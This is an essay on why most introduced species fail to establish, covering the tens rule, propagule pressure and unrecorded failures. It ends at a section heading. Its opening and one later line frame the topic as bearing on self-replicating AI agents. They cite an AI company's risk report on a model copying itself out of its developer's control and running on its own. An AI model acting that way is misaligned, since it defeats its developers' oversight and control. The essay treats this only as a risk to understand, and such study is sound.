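# Why most introduced species fail to establish: the tens rule, propagule pressure, and what they suggest about self-replicating AI agents

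## Stages of an introduction and how they are counted

An introduced species is one people have moved outside its native range, on purpose or by accident, and then released or let escape. Farmers, hunters, gardeners and cargo ships have moved many species this way, and most of them died out in the new place. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) counted more than 37,000 that lasted. Biologists record about 200 new arrivals a year.

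Some of these populations began with very few animals. Around 100 European starlings reached New York in 1890 and 1891, and within a century North America had about 200 million (Zichello, DeLiberto and colleagues, 2024, *Recent beak evolution in North American starlings after invasion*), though recent estimates are less than half that. Rabbits spread across most of Australia from a shipment of 24. The question is why most introductions fail when a few dozen founders have sometimes been enough to populate a continent.

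Some reported successes of small introductions rest on poor records. King and Reed (2016), in *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common*, traced 23 reports of bird populations said to have grown from fewer than 30 founders back to their original sources. The sources supported two of the reports: canaries on Midway Atoll, where people had removed the cats and kept feeders stocked for years, and tree sparrows in St. Louis. In the other 21 cases, the sources gave no reliable number, other releases nearby could have added to the population, or the birds might have flown in on their own. Those 21 reports may still be true, but the findings suggest that very small introductions succeed less often than reference books imply.

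The question also interests people who study AI, who want to know whether a software agent that can copy itself would last if it were released or escaped. Anthropic, an AI company, lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" (roughly, a model copying itself out of its developer's control and running on its own) among the pathways in its risk report.

### The stages, with the rabbit as example

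Biologists divide the path from native range to widespread pest into stages because a species can fail at any point. Zoologists long defined the stages by the status a population had reached, while botanists defined them by the obstacles in its way. Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues merged the two schemes in 2011 in *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*. Their framework has four stages (transport, introduction, establishment and spread) and six barriers: geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal, and the unfamiliar environments met during spread.

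A species passes the transport stage when live individuals arrive somewhere it does not naturally occur. Animals still in captivity there have passed only this stage. Rabbits reached mainland Australia in 1788, when the First Fleet, the ships that founded the British colony, brought five domestic rabbits to Sydney. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) cites records of over 90 importations before 1859.

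The next stage is release or escape, which Blackburn and colleagues call introduction. At least 30 percent of the early rabbit importations (27 or more) were recorded as releases into the wild. Many species never reach this stage. Most house plants stay indoors, and the insect *Temnocerus debilis*, which Australian researchers imported as a possible control for a weed, stayed in quarantine after the authorities rejected an application to release it. Other organisms skip captivity, such as marine animals in ballast water, which go straight from a ship's tank into the new sea.

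An introduced population is established once it sustains itself by reproduction without further releases. Blackburn and colleagues distinguish several ways a population can fail to establish. Pet budgerigars that escape in Britain, for example, soon die. A free-flying flock on the island of Tresco, off Cornwall, survived and bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people gave it food and shelter, so it does not count as established.

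One good breeding season is weak evidence that a species has established, because growth compounds from year to year. Suppose a population alternates between good years, when it doubles, and bad years, when it loses 60 percent. Every two years it multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it shrinks towards nothing, even though its average yearly multiplier is (2 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.2. Blackburn and colleagues therefore tie establishment to the geometric mean of growth, which accounts for compounding. Both botanists and zoologists usually require a population to persist for several generations before they call it established.

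The number of generations a population must last to count as established is a judgment call. The crested myna, an Asian starling, arrived in Vancouver in the 1890s, reached about 20,000 birds in the late 1920s, and died out there in 2003. King and Reed ask whether that counts as a success or a failure. By the definition above, the mynas established and the population later failed. Researchers would have recorded the same release as a success in 1930 and a failure in 2010.

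Most of the early Australian rabbits either died out or stayed where they were. The rabbits in Sydney have lived there for a very long time without spreading. Four that Alves and colleagues sampled have mostly domestic ancestry, which fits descent from the 1788 animals or from other early releases of tame stock.

Spread begins when individuals survive and breed well away from the point of release. *The spread of non-native species*, a recent review, finds that biologists have no widely accepted threshold for how far away that must be. The rabbit's spread in Australia was extensive enough to count without one. On Christmas Day 1859, 24 rabbits arrived in Melbourne for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted something to hunt on his estate, Barwon Park. Within three years the local press put their number in the thousands, and in 1865 Austin reported killing 20,000. Their descendants advanced at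 about 100 kilometres a year and in 50 years covered an area 13 times the size of the rabbit's native range in Iberia. In each new district the rabbits in effect had to establish themselves again, under conditions less and less like those at Barwon Park.

Austin's rabbits spread across the mainland after 70 years in which other introductions had failed or stayed local. Alves and colleagues credit the wild ancestry of his animals. They compared DNA from 62 mainland rabbits and found that 57, from sites thousands of kilometres apart, belonged to one genetic group whose diversity falls with distance from Barwon Park. Farmers had also made the country easier for any rabbit by clearing pasture and killing predators, but if that were the whole explanation, several local populations should have expanded at once. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since a lineage with a head start could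 have overrun the others before they began to spread. New Zealand offers some support for it, because rabbits had lived there for decades but became a pest only in the 1860s, around the time when settlers brought in some of Austin's stock.

Blackburn and colleagues leave harm out of their sequence of stages and treat it as a separate question, because an introduced species can do harm before it spreads or even establishes. A single fox that got onto Garden Island in Western Australia did damage without founding a population. Popular accounts put harm last, after a species has spread, as rabbits have in Australia. Rabbits now affect 322 threatened species there and cost farmers more than 200 million Australian dollars a year, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*.

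"Invasive" is the most contested word in the field. In the broadest usage, an invasive species is an established species that spreads widely or does harm, and authors differ over which of the two they mean. Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science*, avoid the word in their own categories because of this dispute. Soto and Balzani, in *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science*, reserve it for populations that are spreading rapidly or have recently done so. Roy and colleagues also require evidence of harm, and by that test a little over 3,500 of the 37,000 established species qualify, or just under a tenth. IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* shows that the share varies considerably by group, from 6 percent for plants to 14 percent for vertebrates and 22 percent for invertebrates. Species whose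 effects nobody has studied are not counted as harmful, so these are closer to minimum figures, and a count based on spread alone would give different ones.

### One release of 100 or ten releases of 10

Chance strongly affects small groups, so biologists want to know how many individuals were released. Propagule size is the number of individuals in one release, propagule number is the number of separate releases, and propagule pressure is the total number of individuals of a species released at a place, over all releases. For example, a single release of 100 finches has a propagule size of 100 and a propagule number of 1. Releasing 10 finches once a year for ten years gives the same propagule pressure, 100, with a propagule size of 10 and a propagule number of 10.

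Whether it matters how 100 finches are divided among releases depends on how closely the birds' fates are linked. If each bird had an independent 1 percent chance of founding a lasting population, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, however the birds were grouped. But real birds need mates and share the weather. A group of ten may by chance contain nine males, and one storm may kill all 100 birds if they are released together. According to *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, larger releases mainly guard against demographic stochasticity (chance variation in which individuals die or reproduce), while more numerous releases mainly guard against environmental stochasticity (chance variation in conditions that affects all individuals together). Experiments have not settled which protection matters more. Sinclair and Arnott, in *strength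 in size not numbers*, found that release size mattered more in sexually reproducing populations, whereas *Parsing propagule pressure* (2017) reports that the number of introductions drove success in a novel environment.

The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a "place". At Barwon Park, the rabbit had a propagule size of 24 and a propagule number of 1. If the place is mainland Australia, the propagule number is 28 or more. Foxes, by contrast, were released repeatedly in one district. *The genetic signature left by the range expansion of red foxes* reports that hunters near Geelong released between several dozen and a few hundred foxes, on at least five occasions, between 1845 and 1873, and that the animals became established in the district only between 1874 and 1878.

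Austin's family had collected only 13 rabbits, six of them young wild ones from the nest and seven from villagers' hutches. The University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* explains the increase to 24 by breeding before or during the 80-day voyage.

### Species, events and individuals

How often introductions succeed depends on whether one counts species, introduction events (separate releases), or individuals released. Suppose people release five species at twenty sites, far enough apart that the releases never mix. Species A goes to ten sites, in four groups of 80 and six of 30, and only the groups of 80 last. Species B goes to six sites, in one group of 40 and five of 4, and only the group of 40 lasts. The other three species fail everywhere they are released.

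| Species | Releases | Releases that established | Individuals released | Individuals in releases that established | Species established anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 500 | 320 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 1 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | No |
| D | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | No |
| E | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | No |
| Total | 20 | 5 | 600 | 360 | 2 of 5 |
| Success rate | | 25% | | 60% | 40% |

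All three percentages are correct, so a writer can cite 25 percent to show that introductions usually fail, or 60 percent to show that most released animals belonged to groups that took hold. Repeated attempts can easily lower a species' average success rate, but they can't lower its record of having established somewhere. If people release species A at ten more sites and fail at every one, the rate per event drops from 25 to 17 percent, while the rate per species stays at 40. If one of those ten releases had instead been of species C and had succeeded, the rate per species would have risen to 60 percent.

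In the finch example, if each bird has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the single release of 100 succeeds 63 percent of the time, while each release of 10 succeeds just under 10 percent of the time. The species has the same overall chance of establishing either way, but a table that counts each release separately would show a much lower success rate for the ten small releases.

Real records show the same pattern as the invented ones. Zichello and colleagues list ten recorded starling introductions to North America, of which only those to New York and Oregon established, and the Oregon birds had gone by 1900. The starling is one success out of one if we count species, but if we count events its success rate is between 10 and 40 percent, depending on whether releases in successive years at one place count separately and whether the Oregon population, which lasted eleven years, counts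 as established. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds in New Zealand* covers nine sites in New Zealand, Australia and the United States between 1850 and 1900. Of four European birds in that paper, the skylark and the goldfinch each established at six sites out of nine, the chaffinch at four out of eight, and the robin at none out of eight. That makes three species out of four, but 16 attempts out of 34, where an attempt is one species at one site and may include several releases.

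So a success rate means little without its unit and its starting point. The tens rule is the generalization that about one in ten species passes each step, so a success rate per release cannot directly confirm or refute it. The starting point matters because people chose which species to move. Clout (2010), in *Invaders on the Wing*, notes that more than half of all known bird introductions involve just five families, which contain under 15 percent of living bird species. Comparing established birds with all the world's birds would therefore confuse which species survive with which species hunters and cage-bird keepers preferred. Blackburn and colleagues recommend comparing the successes at a stage only with the failures at that stage.

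Individuals are the hardest of the three to count. Reference books say Miami's red-whiskered bulbuls descend from 10 or 20 founders, and King and Reed traced that number to an early account, where it was inferred from the later population. A population started by fewer than five pairs would have had to grow by more than 50 percent a year, which seemed too fast, and more than ten pairs seemed too many given what residents remembered. If a study uses that figure to test whether founding numbers predict survival, its result depends partly on this guess.

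## The tens rule and its tests

The best-known figure for how many introduced species succeed is one in ten. It goes back to Mark Williamson, an ecologist at the University of York, and K. C. Brown, who analysed invasions in Britain in 1986. Over the next ten years Williamson developed it into the tens rule, which holds that about 10 percent of the species that people bring to a new region get into the wild, about 10 percent of those establish, and about 10 percent of the established species become pests.

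Some versions of the rule have fewer steps, which changes their predictions. In 1993 Williamson called it the 10:10 rule and started from species already living in the wild, which left two steps. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) gives a version in which a tenth of imported organisms establish. This version merges release and establishment into one step, so it predicts ten times as many established species as the full rule.

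In 1996 Williamson counted any rate from 5 to 20 percent as fitting the tens rule, a range he based partly on confidence intervals, according to *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012). He also accepted exceptions, such as the natural enemies that people release against weeds. Of these, 61 percent established, partly because the releases were large.

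Williamson used the rule in 1993 to assess the risk of releasing genetically modified organisms. He expected most to have little ecological effect and a few to do real damage, and he argued for field trials and monitoring.

The 10 percent figure does not come from a theory. Jeschke and Pyšek write in a chapter of *Invasion Biology* (Jeschke and Heger, 2018) that it was simply picked to express the idea that most species fail. That is a little harsh, since Williamson compared the rule with data on British plants and found an adequate fit. But a fit to one country's plants does not justify expecting the same rate for mammals. It is also unclear why a species should be as likely to escape from a garden as to become a pest once it has escaped.

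### What the rule predicts for 1,000 species

The rates at the three steps multiply, so a modest change in the rate makes a large difference to the number of pests. The table shows how many of 1,000 imported species would remain after each step at five different rates.

| Rate at each step | Get into the wild | Establish | Become pests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
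| 20% | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 62.5 | 15.6 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 |

Williamson's tolerance alone allows for anything from one pest in 8,000 imported species to one in 125, a 64-fold difference. If half the species pass each step, one imported species in eight becomes a pest. These differences matter to governments because, as Jeschke and Pyšek note, models of whether border controls are worth their cost are sensitive to the probabilities used in them.

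### Tests on mammals, birds and fish

In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2005) counted how many of all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent people had introduced to the other, how many of those had established, and how many of the established species had spread. People had introduced only about 5 percent of the native species. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread.

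Out of 1,000 native species, then, about 50 crossed the Atlantic and got into the wild, 25 established, and 12 or 13 spread. From the same 50, the tens rule predicts that five establish, with an even chance of one spreading. The 5 percent that got into the wild doesn't test the rule's first step, because the rule starts with species that people have already imported, while Jeschke and Strayer started with every native species, including those nobody ever tried to move. They concluded that the best way to control invasive vertebrates is to introduce fewer of them, because so many succeed once they are out.

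The pattern also holds outside the North Atlantic. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, analysed introductions worldwide and found that 79 percent of introduced mammal species and 50 percent of introduced bird species had established. Of these, 63 percent of the mammals and 34 percent of the birds had become invasive. Multiplying the averages gives about 50 invasive species for every 100 mammal species introduced and 17 for every 100 bird species, whereas the tens rule predicts one.

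Jeschke had no worldwide data on propagule pressure, so his results can't show whether mammals survive better than birds in new places or whether people released mammals more often and in larger groups. He also found no significant link between success and the size of the island or continent, although many biologists expect islands to be easier to invade.

### Tests across all groups

Vertebrates are a small part of the living world, so a general rule needs tests on other groups too. Jeschke and colleagues searched the literature for tests of six popular invasion hypotheses and found 74 tests of the tens rule. Fifty of these covered the step from release to establishment, and only seven covered the step from import to release. The researchers counted a rate between 5 and 20 percent as support for the rule, a rate above 25 percent as evidence against it, and anything else as undecided.

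Only 28 percent of the tests supported the rule, even though the scoring favoured it. A success rate of 1 percent, a tenth of the predicted rate, would have counted as undecided. Support was stronger among plants and invertebrates than among vertebrates, but no more than half the tests in any group supported the rule.

Support was also 10 percentage points lower in the later half of the studies than in the earlier half. The decline was statistically significant across the six hypotheses taken together, but small for the tens rule. Such declines are common in science. Journals may at first prefer results that support a new idea and later prefer results that contradict it, and researchers tend to start with the organisms in which they expect to see an effect.

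Jeschke and Pyšek measured how far off the tens rule is by estimating the rates directly, rather than counting studies for and against it. They enlarged the 2012 data set to 102 tests from 65 publications and used a weighted average that allows the true rate to vary between studies. More than 40 percent of introduced species established, and more than 30 percent of established species spread. Too few studies covered the step from import to release for a firm result.

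Like Blackburn and colleagues, they treated harm separately. About one in four established species did significant harm. On average, 16 percent of introduced species went on to do harm, compared with the 1 percent implied by two steps of the rule. The rates differed greatly by group, as the next table shows. The number of tests is in brackets.

| | Plants and algae | Invertebrates | Vertebrates |
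|---|---|---|---|
| Species that pass a step between import and spread | 24% (21) | 23% (8) | 51% (34) |
| Established species that do significant harm | 18% (6) | over 30% (4) | over 30% (6) |
| Introduced species that do significant harm | 6% (8) | 15% (3) | too few tests (2) |

More than half of the tests in the top row concern vertebrates, because biologists have the best records of failed introductions for birds and mammals. A random sample of introduced species would contain far more plants and insects, so the overall establishment rate of more than 40 percent is probably too high for introduced species in general. The figures for harm come from a handful of studies that define harm in different ways.

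Jeschke and Pyšek propose replacing the tens rule with a 50 percent rule for vertebrates and a 25 percent rule for everything else, though they admit that these have no more theoretical support than the original. They call the tens rule a kind of "zombie idea", one that survives repeated refutation because it is appealing and has no equally simple replacement. In a survey of more than 350 experts, the tens rule was the seventh best known of 33 hypotheses about invasions. Biologists now cite the criticism along with the rule. For example, *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* introduces both, together with the 25 percent alternative.

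These tests are not fully independent, because Jonathan Jeschke is an author of all four and the 2018 analysis reuses most of the data from 2012. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) checked the last step separately in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, compiling a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plant species. They define an invasive species as an established one with negative impacts. In places with at least 2,000 recorded non-native species, between 7.2 and 33.8 percent of established plant species were invasive. The rates were higher on islands than on mainlands, and higher in the tropics, which many ecologists had thought resistant to invasion. Pfadenhauer and Bradley conclude that 10 percent is too low for most of the world and that a single figure is a poor guide anywhere.

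### Why the rates differ

All these tests count species, so the success rate rises as people keep introducing the same ones, provided that few established populations later die out. If each introduction independently has a 10 percent chance of success, 10 percent of species will have established after one introduction each, 41 percent after five (1 − 0.9^5), and 65 percent after ten. So a success rate of 50 percent per species could arise even if only about one introduction in ten succeeded. This may explain part of the high rate for birds and mammals, since people released many of them repeatedly, as they did rabbits in Australia.

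People also chose which vertebrates to release. Someone who imports deer for hunting can pick a species suited to the climate, release healthy animals and feed them through the first winter, while a beetle that arrives in a packing crate gets no such help. The biological control agents released against weeds had similar advantages. Accidental arrivals might well fail more often, but most failures leave no record, so their failure rate is hard to calculate.

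Slow-growing plants may also need decades to establish. *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011) covers 7,866 ornamental plant species grown in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. Of these, 420, or 5.3 percent, had established in the wild. But of the 815 species introduced more than 80 years earlier, 31 percent had established, compared with 2.4 percent of the rest. Early settlers may have favoured hardier plants or planted them more widely, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, many of the recent arrivals have probably not had enough time to establish.

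These plants started in gardens, so under the full form of the rule they had two steps to pass, escape and establishment. The rule therefore predicts a rate of 1 percent, or 4 percent at the top of Williamson's range. The overall rate was 5.3 percent, which would fit his range for a single step but is too high for two. The older plants exceeded the prediction several times over.

A larger study area also raises the rate. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that a species released in both Liechtenstein and the United States is more likely to find a suitable climate and habitat somewhere in the United States. The same applies to the step from establishment to harm. Suppose the same ten plants have established in two neighbouring countries, and a different one is invasive in each. The rate is 10 percent in either country but 20 percent for the two together. Pfadenhauer and Bradley found this pattern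 in real data, with an average of 17 percent for countries and 25 percent for continents.

The result also depends on what counts as a "pest" or "invasive" species. Of the Hawaiian ornamentals, 141 count as weeds, while the state lists only 39 as noxious. If all of these are among the 420 established species, 34 percent of established plants became pests by the first standard and 9 percent by the second. Only the second is close to the rule's 10 percent. Similar definitions can also give different results. IPBES and Pfadenhauer and Bradley both meant to measure harm, but IPBES's figure for plants is 6 percent worldwide, about a third of Pfadenhauer and Bradley's average for a single country. The two groups probably accepted different evidence of harm.

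A figure near 10 percent can also appear where the tens rule predicts a different one. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* reports that 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plant species, or 10.4 percent, are classified as invasive. But the 26,242 include species that have not established, so the rule predicts that at most 1 percent of them would be invasive. Botanists expect a further 5,907 of these species to become weeds, which would bring the share to 33 percent.

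Suckling and Sforza found another match to the tens rule. Of 512 biocontrol agents released against weeds, 8.4 percent attacked some other plant and 0.8 percent reduced its populations, and they suggest applying the rule to these two steps. Neither step concerns establishment or spread, though, and if people can choose the steps after seeing the data, they will often find a ratio of one in ten somewhere.

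### What remains of the rule

Even if the tens rule was only ever a rough statistical summary, as defenders can argue, it has to lie near the middle of the data. Musseau and colleagues describe it in much the same way, as a statistical prediction that researchers compare with lists of introduced species. Such a summary can have a few exceptions, and Williamson named some himself. But vertebrates are too large a group to treat as an exception, and their establishment rates of 50 percent or more are at least two and a half times the top of his range.

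The rule does better at the step from establishment to harm. *Pressure from invasive species*, a set of statistics from JNCC, the British government's nature adviser, lists 3,343 non-native species in Great Britain, where the rule began. Of these, 2,074 have established, and it counts 195 of those, or 9.4 percent, as invasive because they harm native wildlife. The share is lower if an invasive species must also be widespread. The next edition counts 108 invasive species, or 5.2 percent of the established ones, that occupy at least a tenth of the country's land area or coastline.

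Roy and colleagues reported a worldwide share of just under a tenth, close to the British one. Neither figure includes harm that nobody has studied, and the reviews that looked for harm more broadly found rates about twice as high. So one in ten is a fair estimate of the share of established species with well-documented harmful effects, but it is probably too low for the share that do harm.

In the British list, 62 percent of recorded species have established, six times what the rule predicts. In *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012) argue that such tests overstate success because many failed introductions go unreported.

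Unrecorded failures could reconcile the records with the rule more easily for some groups than for others. Of every 100 recorded introductions of mammal species, 79 succeeded and 21 failed. Lowering that success rate to 20 percent, the top of Williamson's range, would require another 295 unrecorded failures, or 14 for each recorded one. Birds, with a success rate of 50 percent, would require three for each recorded one. Plants and invertebrates pass a step about 24 percent of the time, and if that rate holds for establishment, they would require only one unrecorded failure for every four recorded. Even a rate of exactly 10 percent would require only about two for each recorded one, which is easy to believe of seeds and insects that arrive unnoticed. The rule is almost certainly wrong for mammals, but it could still be roughly right for the establishment of plants and invertebrates.

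## How unrecorded failures distort success rates

An introduced population that dies out quickly leaves little evidence. If four finches escape from an aviary and a cat eats them by autumn, no museum receives a specimen, no birdwatcher reports them the next spring, and biologists have nothing to publish. People get a new chance to notice a population each year it survives. If that chance is 5 percent a year, a population that lasts two years has about a 10 percent chance of being recorded, and one that lasts 50 years has a 92 percent chance.

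The result is survivorship bias, a distortion caused by recording successes more often than failures. The same bias would affect a count of escaped AI agents if nobody reported the ones that soon stopped running.

Failures are most likely to go unrecorded when the introduction was accidental, because often nobody knows it happened. *Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history*, a comparison of frog and toad introductions, notes that its records are biased towards successes, especially for unintentional releases, and calls this a universal problem in comparative studies of invasive species. The comparison also had to leave out introductions with unknown outcomes, many of which were probably failures that nobody followed up.

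### The recording formula

Let p be the true share of introductions that succeed, a the share of successes that people record, and b the share of failures that they record. Then:

observed rate = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The numerator is the recorded successes and the denominator is all recorded introductions. With 1,000 introductions, p = 10%, a = 100% and b = 20%, the records include all 100 successes and 180 of the 900 failures. The observed success rate is therefore 100 / 280, or 36%. The table shows the result for other levels of recording.

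| Successes recorded (a) | Failures recorded (b) | Observed rate when the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters, because the observed odds of success (successes per failure) are the true odds multiplied by a/b. Records that miss half of the successes and half of the failures still give the right rate, as the fifth row shows. Jeschke found that half of introduced bird species had established, which is odds of 1 to 1. For the true rate to be 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, people would have to record successes nine times as completely as failures. That is possible, since the finch example gave a ratio of about that size, but the example used an invented recording rate.

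The last row shows the opposite bias. A government ledger lists every failed release, but people sometimes miss an established population because it is small, shy or hard to identify, which makes the observed success rate too low.

Unrecorded failures should distort counts of species less than counts of releases, because a failed species is missing from the records only if all its releases are. If people record one failed release in five, a species that failed at five sites has a 67 percent chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.8^5).

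Bird catalogues give a rough check on how much unrecorded failures distort success rates. John Long's 1981 catalogue listed 426 introduced species, of which a little over 200 had established. By March 2014, a worldwide database built from almost 700 publications, with help from more than 600 organisations and experts, listed 973 introduced species, of which 420 had established. The number of species had more than doubled, but the success rate had fallen only from just under half to 43 percent. The comparison is imperfect because many of the added species were introduced after Long's book, but Long had evidently missed successes as well as failures. Either the added species succeeded about 40 percent of the time, or the larger search was still much better at finding successes than failures.

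### Birds in Hawaii and Britain

Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff tested for this bias by comparing data on introduced birds in Hawaii and Britain with the data in an earlier study. They concluded that missing failures had inflated the establishment rate. They also found that people report invasive species more readily than other established species, which inflates the rate at the next step. By the same formula, if 10 percent of established species become invasive, and people record all of those but only half of the others, the observed rate is about 18 percent. Williamson had a stake in the answer because he had devised the tens rule, as Jeschke had a stake in the higher rates.

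One of their references for Hawaii, *The Birds of the Hawaiian Islands* (Pyle and Pyle, 2009), lists birds that people released or saw at large there but that never founded a viable population. Pyle and Pyle call the list "undoubtedly incomplete", and repeat the warning in their 2017 edition.

The list includes both well-documented and poorly documented failed introductions of the helmeted guineafowl. Between 1929 and 1939, the territory's Board of Agriculture and Forestry released more than 23,000 of the birds on six islands, and its reports give totals for each island. The birds may have established briefly, but they declined through the 1940s. Earlier releases on private land, in 1874, 1908 and 1914, also failed, and hardly any details of those survive. Without the Board's accounts, we might not know that the later releases were one of the largest failed bird introductions anywhere.

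Other entries have uncertain outcomes. The Board released 858 Barbary partridges on four islands between 1958 and 1961. Ornithologists classed the species as not established in 1972, established in the late 1970s and possibly established in 1981, then removed it from the state checklist in 1983. The red-billed francolin, an African game bird, may be a case of the opposite bias. It is listed as a failure, but people reported it regularly at one ranch until 1995, and Pyle and Pyle think a few may persist. Long's catalogue also listed as a failure a 1959 release of Himalayan snowcocks that apparently never took place.

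### How missing failures mislead explanations

When failures go unrecorded, biologists can also misjudge why introductions succeed. Zenni and Nuñez (2012), in *The elephant in the room*, observe that researchers often treat failed invasions as anecdotes or ignore them. They compared populations that had not become invasive, using species that are invasive elsewhere. This design is useful because a species' general traits alone cannot explain why it fails in one country if it thrives in another.

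Five explanations for failure recurred: too few individuals released, an unsuitable physical environment, resistance from species already there, genetic constraints, and the loss of partners such as pollinators. Zenni and Nuñez also identified kinds of research that could produce wrong results without data on failures, including studies of species' traits, maps of where a species could live, and comparisons of how easily habitats are invaded.

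The formula shows how uneven records can create a false difference between species. If game birds and songbirds both establish 10 percent of the time, but people record every success, half of the failed game birds and only a tenth of the failed songbirds, the observed success rates are 18 percent for game birds and 53 percent for songbirds. Moulton, Miller and Tillman (2001), in *Patterns of Success Among Introduced Birds in the Hawaiian Islands*, found that perching birds, the group that includes songbirds, had succeeded significantly more often than game birds or pigeons. The reasons are unknown, but better records of failed game birds could explain part of the gap between game birds and perching birds.

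Unrecorded failures probably hide a real effect of propagule pressure more often than they create a false one, because failed small releases are the easiest to miss. Suppose releases of 10 animals succeed 10 percent of the time and releases of 100 succeed 40 percent of the time, so the larger releases succeed four times as often. If people record every success and every failed large release, but only a fifth of the failed small ones, the observed success rates are 36 percent for small releases and 40 percent for large ones, and most of the difference disappears.

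### Waterbirds in Spanish wetlands

Frequent surveys make failures much harder to miss. Staff of the regional environmental authority visited 53 coastal wetlands in eastern Spain nearly every day from March to August each year between 1984 and 2023, counting the waterbirds that bred. Drainage, hunting and pollution had left few birds there, and native species began to return once the wetlands were protected in the late 1980s. *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* (Oro and Tirabassi, 2026) uses these counts to study which colonizations lasted.

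The staff recorded 47 species, so there were 2,491 possible pairings of a species with a wetland, and 640 of them occurred. Oro and Tirabassi treated a pairing as a success if the yearly counts of breeding females added up to more than 1,000. Of the 640 pairings, 102 passed that total, or 16 percent. Oro and Tirabassi describe the result as about 20 percent success and 80 percent failure.

The threshold is admittedly arbitrary, and it measures abundance more than persistence. It amounts to 25 females a year for 40 years. Twenty pairs that bred every year would count as a failure, while a colony of 300 pairs that vanished after four years would count as a success. Small wetlands could hardly meet the threshold. None under 200 hectares had a success, and half of the wetlands covered 80 hectares or less.

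Colonies of the less abundant species lasted 4.3 years on average. Their durations roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a colony had about a one in five chance of ending in any given year, however long it had already lasted. Many species came and went more than once. The analysis covers 960 of these short-lived colonies, so if each of the 102 successes took one attempt, about one attempt in ten succeeded.

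Given an average stay of 4.3 years, a survey done once every ten years would record about 39 percent of the failed attempts. If it recorded all the successes, a true success rate of 10 percent would appear to be 22 percent.

The 80 percent figure itself does not carry over to introduced species. These were native birds returning to a region where most of them had lived before, and healthy populations elsewhere in Europe could supply more. They could also leave. Slender-billed gulls alternated between two wetlands 20 kilometres apart, and other birds may have moved out of the study area too, although Oro and Tirabassi found no other clear case among the abundant species. A finch released on a distant island cannot move elsewhere, and no others of its species fly in to replace it.

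Native birds should be better suited to local conditions, which suggests that introduced species would fail even more often. But people often choose hardy species and release them in large groups. Oro and Tirabassi think most colonizations failed because few birds arrived, but the staff counted breeding birds, not arrivals, so the data can't show whether they are right. The more widely applicable finding is that brief failures can greatly outnumber lasting populations, even where an occasional visitor would see mostly the lasting ones.

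### Planned releases and border inspections

Planned releases leave better records because someone had to pay for the animals and choose a site. Moulton and colleagues could therefore compare the numbers of game birds released on the island of Hawaii, and they found that people had released significantly more birds of the species that succeeded than of those that failed. Game birds are a narrow sample, though, because hunters wanted them and government agencies released them on purpose. The result may not apply to insects carried accidentally in cargo.

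Even these records have gaps. King and Reed point out that the recorded number of animals is often a minimum, which researchers analyse as if it were the actual number. They recommend either using only species with extensive records, including some discussion of whether other releases occurred, or testing how much the results change with different numbers. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* adds that analysts assume releases stopped once a species had established.

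New Zealand's bird records, which underpin several studies of propagule pressure, are also in dispute. Two articles claimed to have found previously unreported introductions from Europe, and researchers, including an author of one of the articles, cited these records as evidence that the earlier studies were unreliable (Pipek et al., 2015).

Border inspections can reveal unplanned arrivals. Since December 2007, the Australian navy has inspected its ships for the Asian green mussel, which clings to hulls. It found the mussel 11 times in a period when 306 naval ships arrived from southeast Asia, a rate of 3.6 percent. All 11 ships had stopped in Singapore, and the rate among the 120 arrivals from there was 9.2 percent. If merchant ships carried the mussel at the midpoint of these rates, 6.4 percent, thousands of them would have brought it to Australia over 50 years. Yet the mussel has not established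 there, and a population discovered in Queensland in 2001 did not last.

An estimate of unseen arrivals can change a forecast. If a biologist starts with a guess that a species has about a 6 percent chance of establishing per ship, and gives that guess the same weight as 2 successes in 32 arrivals, another 100 ships without a success lower the estimate to 2 in 132, or 1.5 percent. Biologists had expected northern Australia to suit the mussel because the water is warm enough, but thousands of failures are a reason to doubt that it does.

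The number of failures is an estimate, though, and merchant ships may carry more or fewer mussels than naval ships. A mussel on a hull may also leave port without spawning, in which case it was never introduced in the sense that matters here. Similarly, an insect killed by a customs inspector never had a chance to establish, so it is evidence of an arrival and not of a failed population. Inspectors also search hardest for known pests, and the green mussel was on Australia's list of likely invaders. If nobody is looking for a species, both its arrivals and its failures can go unrecorded.

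## Why small founding populations die out

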